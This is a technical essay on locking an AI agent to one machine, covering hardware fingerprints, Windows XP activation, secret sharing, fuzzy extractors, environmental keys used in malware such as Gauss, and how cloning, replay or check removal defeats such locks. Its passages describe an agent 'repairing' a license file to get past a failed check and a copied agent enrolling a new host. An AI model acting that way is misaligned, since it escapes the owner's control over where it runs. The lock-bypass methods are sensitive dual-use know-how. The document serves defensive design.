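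However, most of these start-up patterns are available only while the machine boots. Other designs change the main memory's timing to provoke errors. They take 3 to 90 milliseconds, but need control over settings that are often inaccessible in closed firmware. No design that uses the main processor has yet worked on an unmodified commercial one. On a rented virtual machine, the provider controls the boot process, memory settings and processor. Li and Merchant also warn that an attacker who controls the operating system may record a response and replay it. If a computer has a TPM, a component that holds keys in hardware, using that will usually be more practical.

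| Reading | Differs between machines of one model | Changes on the rightful machine | Hidden from someone without the machine | In containers and rented virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk and board serial numbers | Yes | When somebody replaces the part | No | Hidden, or supplied by the provider's software |
| MAC address | Yes | With a new card or a changed setting | No | Supplied by software; may change at a restart |
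| Identifier written at installation | Yes, unless both came from one disk image | At reinstallation | Only if the copier lacks the file | May come with the image |
| Driver and system versions | Seldom | At updates | No | Partly copied with the image |
| Speed pattern of a graphics processor | Often | At some restarts and updates | Until somebody records it | Only with direct access to the processor |
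| Start-up pattern of memory | Yes | A few bits at each start | Until somebody records it | Normally out of reach |

A sensible fingerprint for an office workstation uses a few serial numbers and perhaps a timing measurement. For a rented machine, the sensible choice is the provider's ID for the virtual machine.

### From readings to a fingerprint

The program has to put the readings into one fixed form before it hashes them. An operating system may list two disks in a different order after a restart, or report a serial number sometimes in capitals and sometimes in small letters. The program sorts the readings by name, writes them in a consistent format and marks any that are missing. It also puts a separator between them, because otherwise "12" followed by "3" would give the same text as "1" followed by "23".

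On Alder, the line might be "board=MB-4471; disk=D-90213; gpu=G-5C07". Even a small change to the line gives an unrelated hash, so after a disk replacement, no one can tell from the new hash that the board and graphics processor are still the same.

The usual remedy is to hash each reading separately and count the matches. The lock accepts the machine if at least k of the n readings match those taken at enrollment. With a 2-of-3 rule, Alder could get a new disk and continue as before.

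Separate hashes make the serial numbers much easier to guess. The thief with Alder's license file can now work on one serial number at a time, which takes at most 10,000 + 100,000 + 65,536 attempts, or about 176,000 instead of 66 trillion. Storing only a few bits of each hash can reduce the leak, because many serial numbers then match the stored value.

### The hardware comparison in Windows

Windows XP combined both ideas, and its Product Activation is unusually well documented. Microsoft described it in the bulletin *Technical Details on Microsoft Product Activation for Windows XP*. Fully Licensed, a small German licensing company, took apart a test version and published its findings in *Inside Windows Product Activation* (2001). According to BetaNews' *Microsoft Downplays Activation Whitepaper* (2001), Microsoft was not concerned about the disclosure and called reverse engineering inevitable.

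Windows took ten readings. For nine of them, it hashed an identification string and kept 3 to 10 bits of the result. The memory value came directly from a table of sizes. A zero meant the part was absent.

| Reading | Bits | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Volume serial number | 10 | One formatted disk |
| MAC address | 10 | One network card |
| Processor serial number | 6 | One processor, if it has such a number |
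| Hard disk | 7 | A model |
| CD drive | 7 | A model |
| Graphics card | 5 | A model |
| SCSI adapter (a disk controller) | 5 | A model |
| IDE controller (another kind) | 4 | A model |
| Processor type | 3 | A model |
| Amount of memory | 3 | A range of sizes |

The bit counts are those of Fully Licensed. Microsoft's table gives the CD drive only six, which leaves the total one bit short of the eight bytes that both accounts describe. (The remaining four bits hold a version number and a mark for notebooks that fit a docking station.)

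To protect privacy, Microsoft kept only a few bits. Six bits allow 64 values, so if all of the more than 100 million PCs sold in a year had processor serial numbers, an average of over 1.5 million would share each value. The drawback for a lock is that a new part occasionally produces the same value as the old one.

In the test version, Windows required reactivation if more than three of the ten values had changed, which is a 7-of-10 rule. Microsoft describes a more generous rule that gives extra weight to the network card. If the card is the same, the user can change up to five of the other nine values without reactivating. If the card is new, or the PC never had one, four changes in total trigger reactivation. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user replaces the motherboard, processor, graphics card and CD drive, doubles the memory and adds a second hard disk without having to reactivate.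 The second disk doesn't count as a change because Windows ignores additions.

Some hardware in a notebook with a docking station appears and disappears every day, so the test version left the graphics card and both disk controllers out of the comparison for these notebooks. Microsoft later raised the limits for them instead, from six changes to nine and from four to seven. For an agent's lock, leaving out parts that are regularly disconnected is cleaner because it does not loosen the check on the rest.

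Microsoft also let PC makers bypass the comparison by tying Windows to information in their machines' firmware. A customer could then replace every part, including the main board, as long as the new board came from the same maker and had the right firmware. This almost eliminates false refusals, but it binds the software to a brand of computer rather than to one machine.

### What tolerance costs

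Suppose a lock takes ten readings, each with a 5 percent chance of changing within a year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten stay the same is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so a lock that requires an exact match would reject about 400 of every 1,000 rightful machines within a year. A 7-of-10 rule accepts a machine with up to three changed readings. The chance of exactly j changes is C(10, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(10−j), where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j readings out of ten. For zero to three changes, the chances add up to 0.599 + 0.315 + 0.075 + 0.010, or 0.999, so the lock would reject about one rightful machine in 1,000.

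The other error grows at the same time. Assume that an unrelated computer has a 10 percent chance of matching any one reading, again independently of the other readings.

| Matches required | Rightful machines refused in a year, per 1,000 | Unrelated machines accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 401 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 9 of 10 | 86 | 1 in 110 million |
| 8 of 10 | 12 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 7 of 10 | 1 | 1 in 110,000 |
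| 6 of 10 | Fewer than 0.1 | 1 in 6,800 |

Requiring seven matches instead of ten makes false acceptance about 91,000 times as likely, but the resulting chance of one in 110,000 still seems harmless. At the accounting firm, a refusal stops the invoice agent for an afternoon, while a false acceptance may give a second agent access to the bank account. Seven or eight matches would be a reasonable choice on these figures.

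Both assumptions of independence are too optimistic, because a main board often has the network card and disk controllers built in. Suppose four of the ten readings depend on the board, which has a 5 percent chance of needing replacement in a year. Each replacement changes all four readings, leaving six matches when the lock requires seven. The lock then refuses 50 machines in 1,000 that year, rather than the one predicted by assuming independence. The designer should therefore count readings that change together as a single reading.

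False acceptance is worse among computers of the same model. Seven of the ten Windows readings identify only a model or a size, so two PCs from the same delivery match on all seven even without any copying, and a 7-of-10 rule would accept every PC in the delivery. Microsoft writes that Windows rechecks the hardware only to reduce the copying of whole hard disks from one PC to another. By its published rule, however, a disk copied to a second PC of the same model would have started without reactivation. The volume serial number is copied with the disk, so only the network card and perhaps the processor's serial number would differ, and the rule allows three differences.

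To tell Alder from an identical Birch, a lock must therefore count only readings that are unique to an individual part, or require some of them to match regardless of which other readings do. Adding readings that the two machines share makes the lock look stricter but doesn't help it tell them apart.

### Rebuilding a key from imperfect readings

If a lock computes a decryption key from the readings, counting matches is not enough, because the key has to be exactly right. Two methods produce the exact key even when only some of the readings match.

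The first is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir invented. With a 2-of-3 rule and a key of 5, the program starts enrollment by choosing a random straight line that has height 5 at position 0, such as y = 5 + 3x. It calculates three points on the line, (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14), and encrypts each with a different one of Alder's serial numbers. It then deletes the key and the line. After a disk repair, the serial numbers of the board and the graphics processor still decrypt (1, 8) and (3, 14). Only one straight line passes through both points, and its height at position 0 is 5. A single point doesn't reveal the key, because lines through it can have any height at position 0. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around. For a 7-of-10 rule, they replace the line with a curve that takes seven points to determine.

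A wrong serial number also unlocks a point, but that point is not on the line. The program may therefore have to try several combinations, up to 120 if 7 of 10 points are needed, until one produces a working key.

Guessing gets easier here too, since the thief needs only the two serial numbers that are easiest to guess. For Alder, these are the board's and the graphics processor's, which have 10,000 × 65,536, or about 655 million, possible combinations. Trying them all takes less than a second at the earlier speed. If seven of ten readings are model names, a thief who knows the model doesn't have to guess.

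The second method suits readings in which a few bits change every time, such as the start-up pattern of memory. *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) defines a procedure that takes a noisy reading w and produces a key R and a public helper string P. Later, combining P with any reading close enough to w gives exactly the same R. The program can store P openly, because R still looks almost perfectly random to someone who has P but no close reading.

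The core of the method is error correction. In a toy example with five memory cells, the program uses only two code words, 00000 and 11111. At enrollment the cells read 10110, and the program happens to choose 11111. It stores a helper string with a 1 wherever the reading and the code word differ, which gives 01001. At a later start, one cell has flipped and the reading is 10010. The program flips the bits marked in the helper string and gets 11011. The nearest code word is 11111, and flipping the same bits in that code word gives 10110, the original reading, which the program never stored. Finally, the program uses a suitable hash function to condense the recovered reading into the key.

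Error correction uses up entropy. Before enrollment, the five cells could have held any of 32 patterns, but anyone who sees 01001 knows that they held either 10110 or 01001. The five cells therefore supply only one bit of the key, and a 128-bit key would need 640 cells. If each cell had a 3 percent chance of flipping, at least one of the 128 groups would have three or more errors in about 3 percent of starts, and the key would be wrong. Better codes lose less entropy and fail less often, but none can produce a key with more entropy than the readings had, so a fuzzy extractor cannot turn guessable serial numbers into a strong key.

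Li and Merchant found that many PUF proposals mention fuzzy extractors, but only a few studies measure how much entropy is left after error correction. A vendor who advertises a 128-bit key from the hardware should be able to give that figure. Dodis and colleagues did not consider attackers who alter the helper string, though later researchers did. The program should therefore reject an altered helper string.

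### Repairs and gradual replacement

Even a lock that tolerates some changes will eventually reject its rightful machine, because the changes add up. In the example with ten readings, 99.9 percent of machines still pass the 7-of-10 rule after one year, but only about 96 percent pass after three years and 83 percent after five. The owner of a rejected machine has to enroll it again.

Microsoft let Windows XP users reactivate over the internet on substantially different hardware four times a year without speaking to anyone. Windows XP originally required reactivation at the first startup after a large hardware change, but its first service pack added a three-day grace period, according to ITPro Today's *Technical details of SP1 changes to Microsoft Product Activation for Windows XP*. Both measures suit a company that would rather lose a sale than annoy a customer. If the owner of an agent adopted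 them, someone could activate the agent on four new machines a year without human review, and could use it on the wrong host for three days after each large change.

Re-enrollment can create a second working copy, since the old enrollment may still be valid. Unity tells customers with node-locked licenses for its Pixyz software to release the license on the old computer before they replace it or change important parts, then activate the new one. If the old computer is broken, they have to contact support, and someone has to decide whether to believe them, because a customer who falsely claims a computer is broken may end up with two licensed computers. If the lock works offline, even an honest release may not be enough, because a backup made before the release can still contain the license.

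A lock that adapts to small changes can be moved to a different machine in steps. In such a design, the program replaces the stored readings with the current ones after each successful start, so that small changes don't add up and force re-enrollment. Under a 7-of-10 rule, each start can bring three new readings, so four starts are enough to replace all ten. The lock would then accept a machine that shares none of the original readings, even though no more than three changed at once. This would take years of repairs or deliberate part-swapping on a physical computer, but only a few edits to the settings on a virtual machine. A backup from before the first change would still run on the original machine.

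Windows XP avoided this problem by storing two sets of values. Fully Licensed found that Windows updated one set whenever the hardware changed and kept the other as it was on the day of activation. Windows always compared the two, so it measured changes from activation, however gradual they were. Replacing the same part several times counted as one change. An agent's lock should do the same and let only an authorized person set a new starting point.

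The agent must not be able to do this. If its account can start the setup mode that the administrator used on Alder, a copy on Birch can enroll Birch. Approval has to require something the agent can't produce, such as a signature made with a key that the firm keeps on another computer.

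## Making the program refuse on the wrong machine

In the simplest design, the program measures its host, compares the resulting fingerprint with a stored value, and exits if they differ. It can also check the fingerprint against a license file that the program's maker has signed, or use the fingerprint as a key to decrypt the rest of the agent. The rightful user won't notice much difference between these designs, but each presents quite different obstacles to a copier.

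### Comparing and exiting

The accounting firm's invoice agent works this way, with Alder's fingerprint, 7c1e, in its license file.

This design uses no secret. Someone on Birch can open the license file and replace 7c1e with Birch's a92d, or edit the program so that it continues whatever the result. Many agent harnesses are readable text in languages such as Python, so the comparison is easy to find. The design is good enough for the forgotten spare workstation, where nobody edits anything, and a programmer can write it in an hour.

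An agent may also undo the check without anyone intending it. Suppose the harness starts the model and then passes it the failed check as an error message. Developers train these models to work past errors, so the model may well "repair" the license file if its account can write to it. The check should run before the model starts, in a program whose files the agent's account can't change, and the model should never receive the result.

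### Signing the license

A digital signature prevents people from forging the license. The maker keeps a private key and builds the matching public key into the program. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes a check with the public key, and any change to the license makes its signature invalid.

To enroll Alder, the administrator sends its fingerprint, 7c1e, to the maker. The maker writes a short license ("invoice agent, machine 7c1e, valid until December 31"), signs it and sends it back. Each time it starts, the program checks the signature, measures the machine and compares the result with the fingerprint in the license. It exits if either check fails. A firm that builds its own agent can issue the licenses itself and keep the private key on a computer the agent can't reach.

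Replacing 7c1e with a92d is now useless, and the program no longer needs a setup mode. Microsoft's Product Activation worked in much the same way, since the customer's software relied on a hash that Microsoft's server had encrypted.

The comparison still runs inside the program, so someone who can edit the program can remove that step, or insert their own public key and sign as many licenses as they like. Alder's license also remains valid on a virtual machine that reports Alder's serial numbers. The signature still helps against casual copiers, and against an agent that can write to its data folder but not to its program files.

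### Using the fingerprint as a key

Riordan and Schneier, in *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (1998), proposed programs that cannot decrypt their own instructions until they find the right data in their surroundings. This was mainly meant to hide what a mobile agent was looking for. For example, an inventor could send an agent to search a patent database for a "smoke detector with snooze alarm" without revealing the idea to the database's owner. The agent would carry only a hash and compare it with the hash of every five-word sequence it found. The same method locks an agent to one machine if the agent looks for that machine's serial numbers.

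In the construction that fits a machine lock best, N is the observation, H is a hash function, M is a value the agent carries, and K is the key:

M = H(H(N))

K = H(N)

On Alder, N is the line of serial numbers, and hashing it once gives K, which begins with 7c1e. K is the fingerprint that the other designs keep in an open file, but here it is the encryption key, so the program must not store it. At enrollment, the program encrypts the agent's credentials and memory with K, hashes K to get M, stores M beside the encrypted files, and erases K. At each later start, it measures the machine and hashes the result twice. If the second hash matches M, the program uses the first hash as the key.

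M does not reveal K because M is the hash of K, and nobody has a practical way to reverse a good hash function. The program still contains a comparison, but only to stop it from trying to use wrongly decrypted files. A copier gains nothing by removing the comparison, because on Birch the altered program would decrypt the files with a key beginning with a92d and get gibberish.

Jansen and Karygiannis note that hosts usually restrict programs from running code they have just created, because it is unsafe. This drawback matters less for today's agents, because credentials, memory and the standing instructions to the model are data, which the program can decrypt without running them as code. (Weights are data too, but encrypting them raises other problems.) For the invoice agent, encrypting the credentials and memory is enough, and the harness can stay readable.

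Riordan and Schneier accept that an attacker who has both the agent and the environment that activates it will get everything. Jansen and Karygiannis note that a host in full control of the agent could alter it to print the decrypted code instead of running it. After one successful decryption, the copier can save the result and use it on any machine. An environmental key therefore mainly protects against a thief who has only the files.

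### Guessing the observation

If the observation is guessable, a thief can still find N by trial. The thief hashes a possible value twice, compares the result with M, and tries the next value if they differ. This is a dictionary search when the values come from a list of likely candidates. Leaving M out of the program would not prevent it, since the thief could also recognize a correct guess by seeing that the files had become readable.

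The time this takes depends on the number of possible values and the guessing rate. *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (Securelist, 2012) reports 489,000 guesses per second on one graphics card, for a scheme that hashes each guess 10,000 times. *Password cracking experts decipher elusive Equation Group crypto hash* (l33tdawg, 2015) reports more than 300 billion guesses per second for a single round of MD5, an old and fast hash function, on a computer that the security company Kaspersky used. The table shows how long it would take to try every value at each rate. Finding the right value takes half that time on average.

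| What the thief has to guess | Possible values | At 489,000 per second | At 300 billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-bit fingerprint | 1 million | 2 seconds | 3.5 millionths of a second |
| 32-bit volume serial number | 4.3 billion | 2.4 hours | 0.01 seconds |
| Alder's three serial numbers (46 bits) | 66 trillion | 4.2 years | 3.6 minutes |
| 128-bit fingerprint | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2 × 10^25 years | 4 × 10^19 years |

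The 20-bit fingerprint is useless as a key at either rate, but the 128-bit one would stay safe under any plausible improvement in computers. These are bits of entropy, so hashing Alder's serial numbers into a 256-bit key does not increase the number of values the thief has to try.

Repeated hashing makes up some of the difference, because the rightful program does the extra work once each time it starts, while the thief has to do it for every guess. If the function took one second on an ordinary computer, searching all of Alder's combinations would take that computer about 2 million years. But a thief who found the board and graphics processor numbers in a purchase record would need to try only the 100,000 possible disk numbers, which would take 28 hours. Trying every value of the 20-bit fingerprint would take 12 days, or about three hours on a hundred rented computers.

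A good list of candidates can matter more than speed. The 300 billion guesses per second were part of an attempt to identify one hash from the Equation group, a spying operation. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes a script, planted in a web forum, that compared the hash of each visitor's username with two stored values. One was the hash of "Unregistered", but the company couldn't identify the other. Its researchers tried for more than two weeks, which at that rate is over 360 quadrillion guesses, enough to try every 58-bit number. Two password specialists then found in a few hours that it was the hash of the Arabic for "unregistered".

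Riordan and Schneier's remedy is to give the thief far more possibilities to try than the program has. Their example uses the names of three computers behind a company's firewall. An office with 200 named computers has 8 million ordered triples of names, which a program can hash in seconds. An outsider choosing from 100 million names on the internet faces 10^24 triples, and trying them all would take about 100,000 years even at the faster rate. This binds the agent to an office network rather than to one machine, which some owners may prefer.

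Relying on machine names only works if outsiders can't learn them. A thief could find the name of a machine inside a company as someone does in another of the paper's examples, by reading mailing-list archives, deceiving employees and guessing at naming conventions ("often a theme").

### The Gauss payload

A spying program called Gauss used this principle in practice. It put files on USB sticks, and those files contained an encrypted payload that would open only on a computer with a particular configuration. Kaspersky recorded more than 2,500 Gauss infections from late May 2012, most of them in the Middle East.

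Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* explains the scheme. The malware collects the names of the folders where Windows looks for programs, and the names of installed programs' folders if they begin with an unusual character, such as "~" or an Arabic or Hebrew letter. It combines the names in pairs and adds a salt, a fixed string of random-looking bytes, to each pair. It then hashes the result 10,000 times and compares the final hash with a stored value. If no pair matches, the malware exits. Otherwise, it hashes the matching pair 10,000 times with a different salt to produce the key.

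The two salts serve the same purpose as the double hash in Riordan and Schneier's construction. The stored value and the key come from the same observation, but knowing the stored value doesn't help anyone calculate the key.

Kaspersky's researchers tried millions of combinations of known names without success and asked the public for help. At the end of the year, Jens Steube, one of the two specialists who later identified the Arabic word, released the free program that reached 489,000 guesses per second. Nobody appears to have published a decryption of the payload in the 14 years since, even though the key is made from folder names.

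Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012) reports that Gauss used a 128-bit key. The key's length explains why people had to guess the folder names instead of the key, but not why they failed. Given a list of a million search folders and a million program folders, Steube's program could test all trillion pairs in 24 days on a single card. The most likely explanation for the failure is that at least one of the two names isn't on anyone's list.

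The owner of an agent can't count on the same advantage. The analysts had several versions of the Gauss files but didn't know which computer the payload was meant for, whereas a thief who takes the invoice agent's files from Alder's backup knows which computer they came from. The same backup may also contain Alder's folder names and inventory records. An environmental key for an agent should therefore include at least one random reading that appears in no backup.

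GrayFish, a later tool of the Equation group, illustrates the second condition. According to Kaspersky, it takes the identifier that Windows assigned to its system folder, hashes it 1,000 times, and uses the result as a decryption key. Guessing names would not produce this key. But Windows keeps the identifier on the disk, so anyone with a complete disk image has it.

Malware developers still use this method. The *Execution Guardrails* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques, was last revised in May 2026 and lists malware that derives keys from volume serial numbers or computer names. The entry advises defenders not to try to prevent the practice, partly because it can keep malware from running on computers other than its intended targets.

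The catalog also includes two cases in which attackers used the Windows Data Protection API, which encrypts data with keys tied to a user account on one machine. An agent's owner can use it too, and it is usually better than a key made from serial numbers because Windows generates the underlying secret at random. However, any program running under the same account can request decryption, and someone with a full disk image may only need to guess the account's password.

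### Checking at the start or repeatedly

Office programs start every morning, so a check at startup is usually enough. An agent may run for weeks, and a clone of its running virtual machine resumes from a point past the startup check, with the keys already in memory. Repeating the check while the agent runs can catch the clone if at least one value it reads differs on the new host.

More checks also mean more false refusals. Suppose one check in 100,000 fails wrongly, perhaps because a disk was slow to respond. A program that checks once a day then has about a 0.4 percent chance of at least one false refusal in a year, and one that checks every hour has about an 8 percent chance. If the program measured again a minute later before refusing, it would avoid most false refusals, though not those with a lasting cause, such as an unplugged drive.

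Checking the host before important actions is more useful than checking it at fixed intervals. The invoice agent could measure its host just before each payment and skip the check while it reads invoices. With an environmental key, this takes almost no extra work. The program derives the key when it needs the bank credentials, decrypts them, makes the payment, and erases both the key and the credentials from memory. If someone clones the agent at any other time, the copy contains neither the key nor the decrypted credentials.

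Riordan and Schneier's idea of nesting takes this further. One key opens a section of the agent that contains another encrypted section, which needs a different key. Quarkslab's *Bradley, hash and decrypt, Gauss* describes Bradley, a malware design with three such layers, each of which computes the key to the next, whereas Gauss seems to decrypt all its parts at once. In the invoice agent, the outer layer could hold the reading tools and the inner one the payment credentials. The inner key should depend on at least one reading that the outer key doesn't use, or the second layer adds little.

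### Work in progress

A check in the middle of a task can cause damage even when the refusal is correct. If the agent stops after sending a payment but before recording it, it may pay the same invoice again when restarted. The agent should record each intended action before taking it, and give each payment a unique number so that the bank can reject a repeat. Programmers already do this to protect against power cuts.

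If an agent on the wrong machine finishes its current task before stopping, it may make a payment that the lock is meant to prevent. A reasonable compromise is to immediately block new actions outside the machine, such as payments and emails, then save the state in encrypted form and exit. Someone on the rightful host can deal with the unfinished task later.

When a copy starts on Birch, its stored memory may list tasks that the original on Alder is still working on. The program must pass the machine check before it reads that list, or it may try to resume tasks that were never interrupted.

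### Stopping, degrading or raising an alarm

Most licensing software either exits or falls back to a limited mode, such as the demonstration mode in Richardson's patent. An agent in limited mode might still read invoices but not pay them, which keeps the office working after a false refusal. But a copy running on Birch could also read the office's documents, so a limited mode is suitable only if they aren't sensitive or the owner keeps them under a separate key.

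A limited agent should simply do fewer things. Some software makers have made unlicensed copies misbehave on purpose, with no explanation. An agent that did this could enter wrong amounts in the accounts, and if the program had refused by mistake, those errors would be in the rightful owner's accounts.

GrayFish has the most extreme response. Kaspersky reports that the whole platform destroys itself if an error occurs while it is starting. That makes sense for spies, who would rather lose a tool than let anyone study it, but little sense for the invoice agent. Someone who copied the agent to Birch could make another copy, while a faulty reading on Alder would destroy the agent and perhaps the only record of its unfinished payments.

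An alarm takes little effort to add and is the most useful response to unnoticed copying. When the check fails, the program can send the owner a short message with the time, the license number and the host's network address. For the forgotten spare workstation, this message is all the owner needs. Someone copying the program deliberately can disconnect the machine from the network first, so the absence of alarms is weak evidence that there are no copies.

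The on-screen message should not list which readings failed, because that would tell a copier what to imitate. But the administrator of a machine with a new disk needs this information, so the program can encrypt the details with the owner's public key and display only a reference number.

### Recovering after a false refusal

If the program only compares and exits, an administrator can measure the machine again and resume work in minutes. With a signed license, the administrator must wait for the maker to sign a new one, which may take a whole weekend if the maker's office is closed. An environmental key can make the lockout permanent. If Alder's main board burns out, the old observation is lost, along with K and everything encrypted with it. A k-of-n rule helps when one or two parts are replaced, but not when the whole machine is lost.

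The owner can avoid this by choosing K at random instead of deriving it from the machine alone. Another of Riordan and Schneier's constructions allows it:

K = H(R1, N) ⊕ R2

The agent carries two values, R1 and R2. The operation ⊕ compares two strings of bits and writes 1 wherever they differ. If K is 1011 and hashing R1 with Alder's readings gives 0110, the program stores R2 = 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. At the next start, it measures Alder, gets 0110 again, and recovers K by calculating 0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011. Without the readings, R2 gives no information about K.

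The owner can then add a second way to recover the same key, K. The administrator generates a random 128-bit recovery code, and the program stores another value, computed from this code instead of the machine's readings. If K is 1011 and the code hashes to 0011, the stored value is 1011 ⊕ 0011 = 1000. After Alder burns out, the administrator types the code on the replacement machine. The program recovers K, measures its new host and stores a new R2 for it, without re-encrypting the files.

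The recovery code works on any computer, so whoever has it can enroll Birch. It belongs on paper in a safe or on a computer the agent can't reach. After using it, the owner should choose a new K, encrypt the files again and replace the agent's credentials, because old backups still open with the old code.

A firm that can't be without its agent for an afternoon can enroll a spare workstation in advance, but the lock won't prevent the agent from running on both machines at once. Before relying on any of these designs, the firm should copy the agent to a machine that isn't enrolled to confirm that it won't run there, then test recovery while the original machine still works.

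## Why a copied or emulated host defeats the check

On Birch, the invoice agent refuses to run because Birch reports the wrong serial numbers. If somebody makes Birch report Alder's serial numbers, the comparison succeeds, the signed license is valid, and the agent derives the correct environmental key. This can happen even if the lock's designer made no mistake, because programs learn about their host from what the host reports.

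### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A program learns about its host only from answers that the host supplies.
2. Whoever controls the host can make it supply the authorized host's answers.
3. A program with the same code, the same files and the same answers does the same thing.

An agent that works on Alder therefore also works on any host that gives the same answers as Alder, and no check made only of software can tell the two hosts apart. The other host may be a clone of Alder or an emulation, which is software that imitates the machine.

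To get a disk's serial number, the agent requests it from the operating system, which calls a driver, which sends a command to the disk. The reply returns through the same layers. On a virtual machine, the "disk" is a program. Anyone who controls one of these layers can change the reply, and the agent receives only text such as "D-90213". The agent also gets the time of day and random numbers from the host.

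The agent's decision is therefore a function of three things:

decision = f(code, files, answers)

If all three inputs to f are the same on both hosts, the decision is the same too, however complicated f is. A designer can add hundreds of questions in an unpredictable order, but that only makes the host more work to imitate.

Riordan and Schneier also assume that the attacker supplies every input and determines the program's state. They call lying about the environment "Cartesian deception". They therefore concede that an attacker with both the agent and its activation environment gets everything, which they say is often not a problem. That is reasonable for their patent search, since a database owner who doesn't already have the idea can't supply the words that unlock the agent. A machine lock lacks this protection, because a licensee or an intruder has the activation environment, which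 is Alder.

### Where the premises can fail

The copier may not know Alder's answers, and can't feasibly guess them if they contain enough entropy. Collecting them can also be risky. In one of Riordan and Schneier's examples, an intrusion detector keeps part of its code encrypted until a particular attack occurs on the local network. An attacker could imitate the network to unlock that code, but would first have to learn a great deal about it, which would probably set off the detector. If the answers stay the same, however, somebody only has to read them once to defeat this protection.

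An imitation may also be slow enough to detect. The agent could time a long calculation and refuse to continue if it takes longer than on Alder, but the host supplies the clock, and an emulator can slow its clock to match. The timing therefore has to come from outside the host. Suppose a server sets a calculation that takes Alder 200 milliseconds, and the network adds 10 to 60. Alder's replies arrive after 210 to 260 milliseconds. An emulator at half speed needs at least 410, so the server can reject it. A virtual machine that is only 5 percent slower replies after 220 to 270, which mostly overlaps with Alder's range. Small slowdowns like this are common because virtual machines run most instructions directly on the physical processor, though imitating special features of a chip can be much slower. Even a perfect timing test would accept another computer of Alder's model.

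The agent can look for signs that its host is virtual. Global Graphics, which makes printing software, issues separate licenses for physical and virtual machines, and its activation server rejects a physical-machine license on a virtual machine. This kind of check stops an unmodified virtual machine, but the host also supplies these signs, so a modified one could hide them. The check would also reject the rightful host of an agent that normally runs on a rented virtual machine.

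The most useful premise to break is that all answers come from the host. A security chip or dongle can break it by holding a secret key that the operating system can't read. The agent sends the chip a number never used before, and the chip computes a reply from that number and the key. Someone who controls the operating system can block the reply but can't produce it without the key.

If the agent itself checks the chip's reply, the check is again a few instructions on the copier's machine, which the copier can remove. Either a server should check the reply, or the chip should hold something the agent can't work without. The design must also prevent remote use of the chip, because an intruder with access to Alder could forward each question from Birch to Alder's chip and send back the answer.

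Riordan and Schneier describe another outside source, a server that releases a new secret each day. An agent encrypted for next Friday can't read its instructions before then, even if the host reports a false date. But the server gives the secret to anyone who requests it, so this controls when the agent runs but not where. To control where, the server would have to identify the requesting machine, and a copied or emulated host could defeat that check too unless the machine has a key of its own.

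### Four ways a lock fails

These failures require different kinds of access, and a measure that prevents one may not prevent the others, although people often call them all "cracking".

| Failure | What the copier needs | Designs it defeats | What counters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning a virtual machine with its identifiers | A copy of the whole virtual machine; no knowledge of the lock | Comparison, signed license, environmental key | A key in physical hardware; a server that notices two clients |
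| Replaying recorded answers | One recording from the authorized host, and control of the new one | The same three | A fresh question each time, answered with a key that can't leave the hardware |
| Removing the check | The program files and the skill to change them; no access to the authorized host | Comparison, signed license | Encrypting what the agent needs, or keeping it on a server |
| Copying the unlocked program from memory | Administrator rights on the authorized host, or a saved image of its memory | All three, and a hardware key that unlocks data into ordinary memory | An enclave; unlocking less, and for a shorter time |

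The environmental key protects only against removal of the check, but that is the one attack a thief with just the files can try.

### Cloned virtual machines

Licensing software vendors acknowledge the cloning problem in their manuals. Thales' *How Clone Protection Schemes Work* explains that Sentinel, a licensing system, hashes several characteristics of the computer at activation. On a virtual machine, it compares the network card's MAC address, processor characteristics, and the UUID, a long number that identifies the machine. According to Thales' *Clone Detection for Virtual Machines*, Sentinel disables the software if any of the three differs and lets it start if all three match. A clone with the original MAC address and UUID therefore passes on any host with the same kind of processor.

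According to Thales' *Protecting Against Cloning*, the system may miss some clones because the company tuned it to avoid disabling rightful machines. It also assumes that customers don't run two machines with the same UUID, MAC address or host name, since these would conflict. Identical MAC addresses conflict only on the same local network, so the assumption is fair for an office network, but a copier can avoid this conflict by running the clone elsewhere. For customers who might accept conflicts to evade the license, Thales recommends its other products, including a hardware key. Copying a virtual machine doesn't copy the physical key, and software tied to the key is not vulnerable to machine cloning, according to Thales' *Detecting Machine Cloning with Sentinel SL Keys*.

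Stricter detection causes trouble for rightful users. Large installations often move a running virtual machine from one physical computer to another to balance the load. Elipse's *How to spot and reprogram a cloned softkey* gives this as the usual reason the company's industrial software reports a clone where none exists. The company's remedy is a setting that makes every physical computer in the group report the same processor characteristics. The setting is legitimate, but it removes one of the differences that could expose a real clone. It also illustrates the second premise, since an administrator can change what the host reports without touching the licensed program.

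A false alarm can leave a legitimate user without a working license. ZEISS's *Hardware changes detected* warns users of the company's imaging software that the licensing system disables a license when changes to a virtual machine suggest duplication. Users cannot restore the license themselves and must contact support. Before adopting such a rule, an accounting firm whose agent runs on rented machines should find out whether its provider moves those machines between physical hosts.

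Checking more identifiers helps less on virtual machines than on physical ones. SoftwareKey's *PLUSNative* advises developers to combine the volume serial number, which a disk image can duplicate, with another identifier. The network card's address is a sensible addition on a physical computer, but a virtual machine stores that address in a settings file, which can be copied along with the disk.

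### Replaying the marker in Windows firmware

The best-documented replay involves System Locked Pre-installation, which PC makers used to tie Windows to their machines' firmware, the software built into the main board. At startup, Windows compared a marker in the firmware with files on the disk. If they matched, Windows ran as activated. Windows Vista (2007) also required a matching certificate and product key.

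Many machines from one maker shared these values, so someone who recorded them from a single machine could reuse them on any number of others. On April 10, about ten weeks after Vista went on sale, Microsoft published a blog post about reported attacks on this system. The company later explained in general terms that the attackers had modified system files and the firmware to imitate the activation that PC makers perform in the factory. They didn't have to break any encryption, since Windows checked for the same values every time.

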